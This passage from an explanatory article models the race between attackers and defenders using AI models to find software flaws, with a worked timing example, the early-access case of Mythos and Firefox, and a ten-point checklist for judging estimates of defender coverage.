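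Suppose the attacker needs 10 days to find a flaw and the defender needs 30. The fix then takes 14 days to release and another 30 for most users to install. If both begin searching on the same day, the attacker can exploit the flaw for 30 + 14 + 30 − 10 = 64 days. A defender that begins 64 days earlier closes this gap for the flaws it finds. The head start doesn't help with the other 150 flaws unless the defender uses the extra time to search more.

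The head start helps defenders much more if they get the stronger model first, as Anthropic arranged for Mythos, because they then match the attacker, at least for a while. In the invented example, that raised coverage from 44% to 80%, although the gap between real models may be smaller or larger. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed about as many security bugs in April 2026 as in the previous 14 months. An attacker who gets a similar model later will have fewer flaws to find in Firefox, but may find plenty in software whose makers had no early access. The advantage also fades as programmers add code, unless defenders search each new version before attackers can.

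### A checklist for other people's estimates

1. Find the denominator. If it is the defender's flaws or all reports, ask how many flaws each side found and convert the figure.
2. Check whether the rate describes a pair or a crowd. For a crowd, ask how many people were searching and how unequal they were.
3. Compare the amount of searching, including the number of runs, the cost and the share of the code that each side read.
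4. Ask whether both sides searched the same version of the code, before anyone fixed the first side's finds.
5. Find out how many flaws the sample contained and who chose them.
6. Look for help that a real defender would not have, such as the right file, a hint or a public patch, and for a count of false alarms.
7. Ask for separate rates for easy and hard flaws, and whether the test included any kind of flaw that only the stronger AI finds. If it didn't, treat the estimate as an upper limit for an attacker that might have such a kind.
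8. Check that two reports count as the same flaw only if fixing one also stops the other.
9. Before accepting a claim that users are safe, find out how many flaws the attack needs, how many substitutes the attacker has, and whether the author assumed independent finds. Recalculate with all-or-nothing finds and see whether the conclusion survives.
10. Look for dates. The estimate should say when the defender starts, when users have the fixes and how quickly the attacker can replace what it loses.
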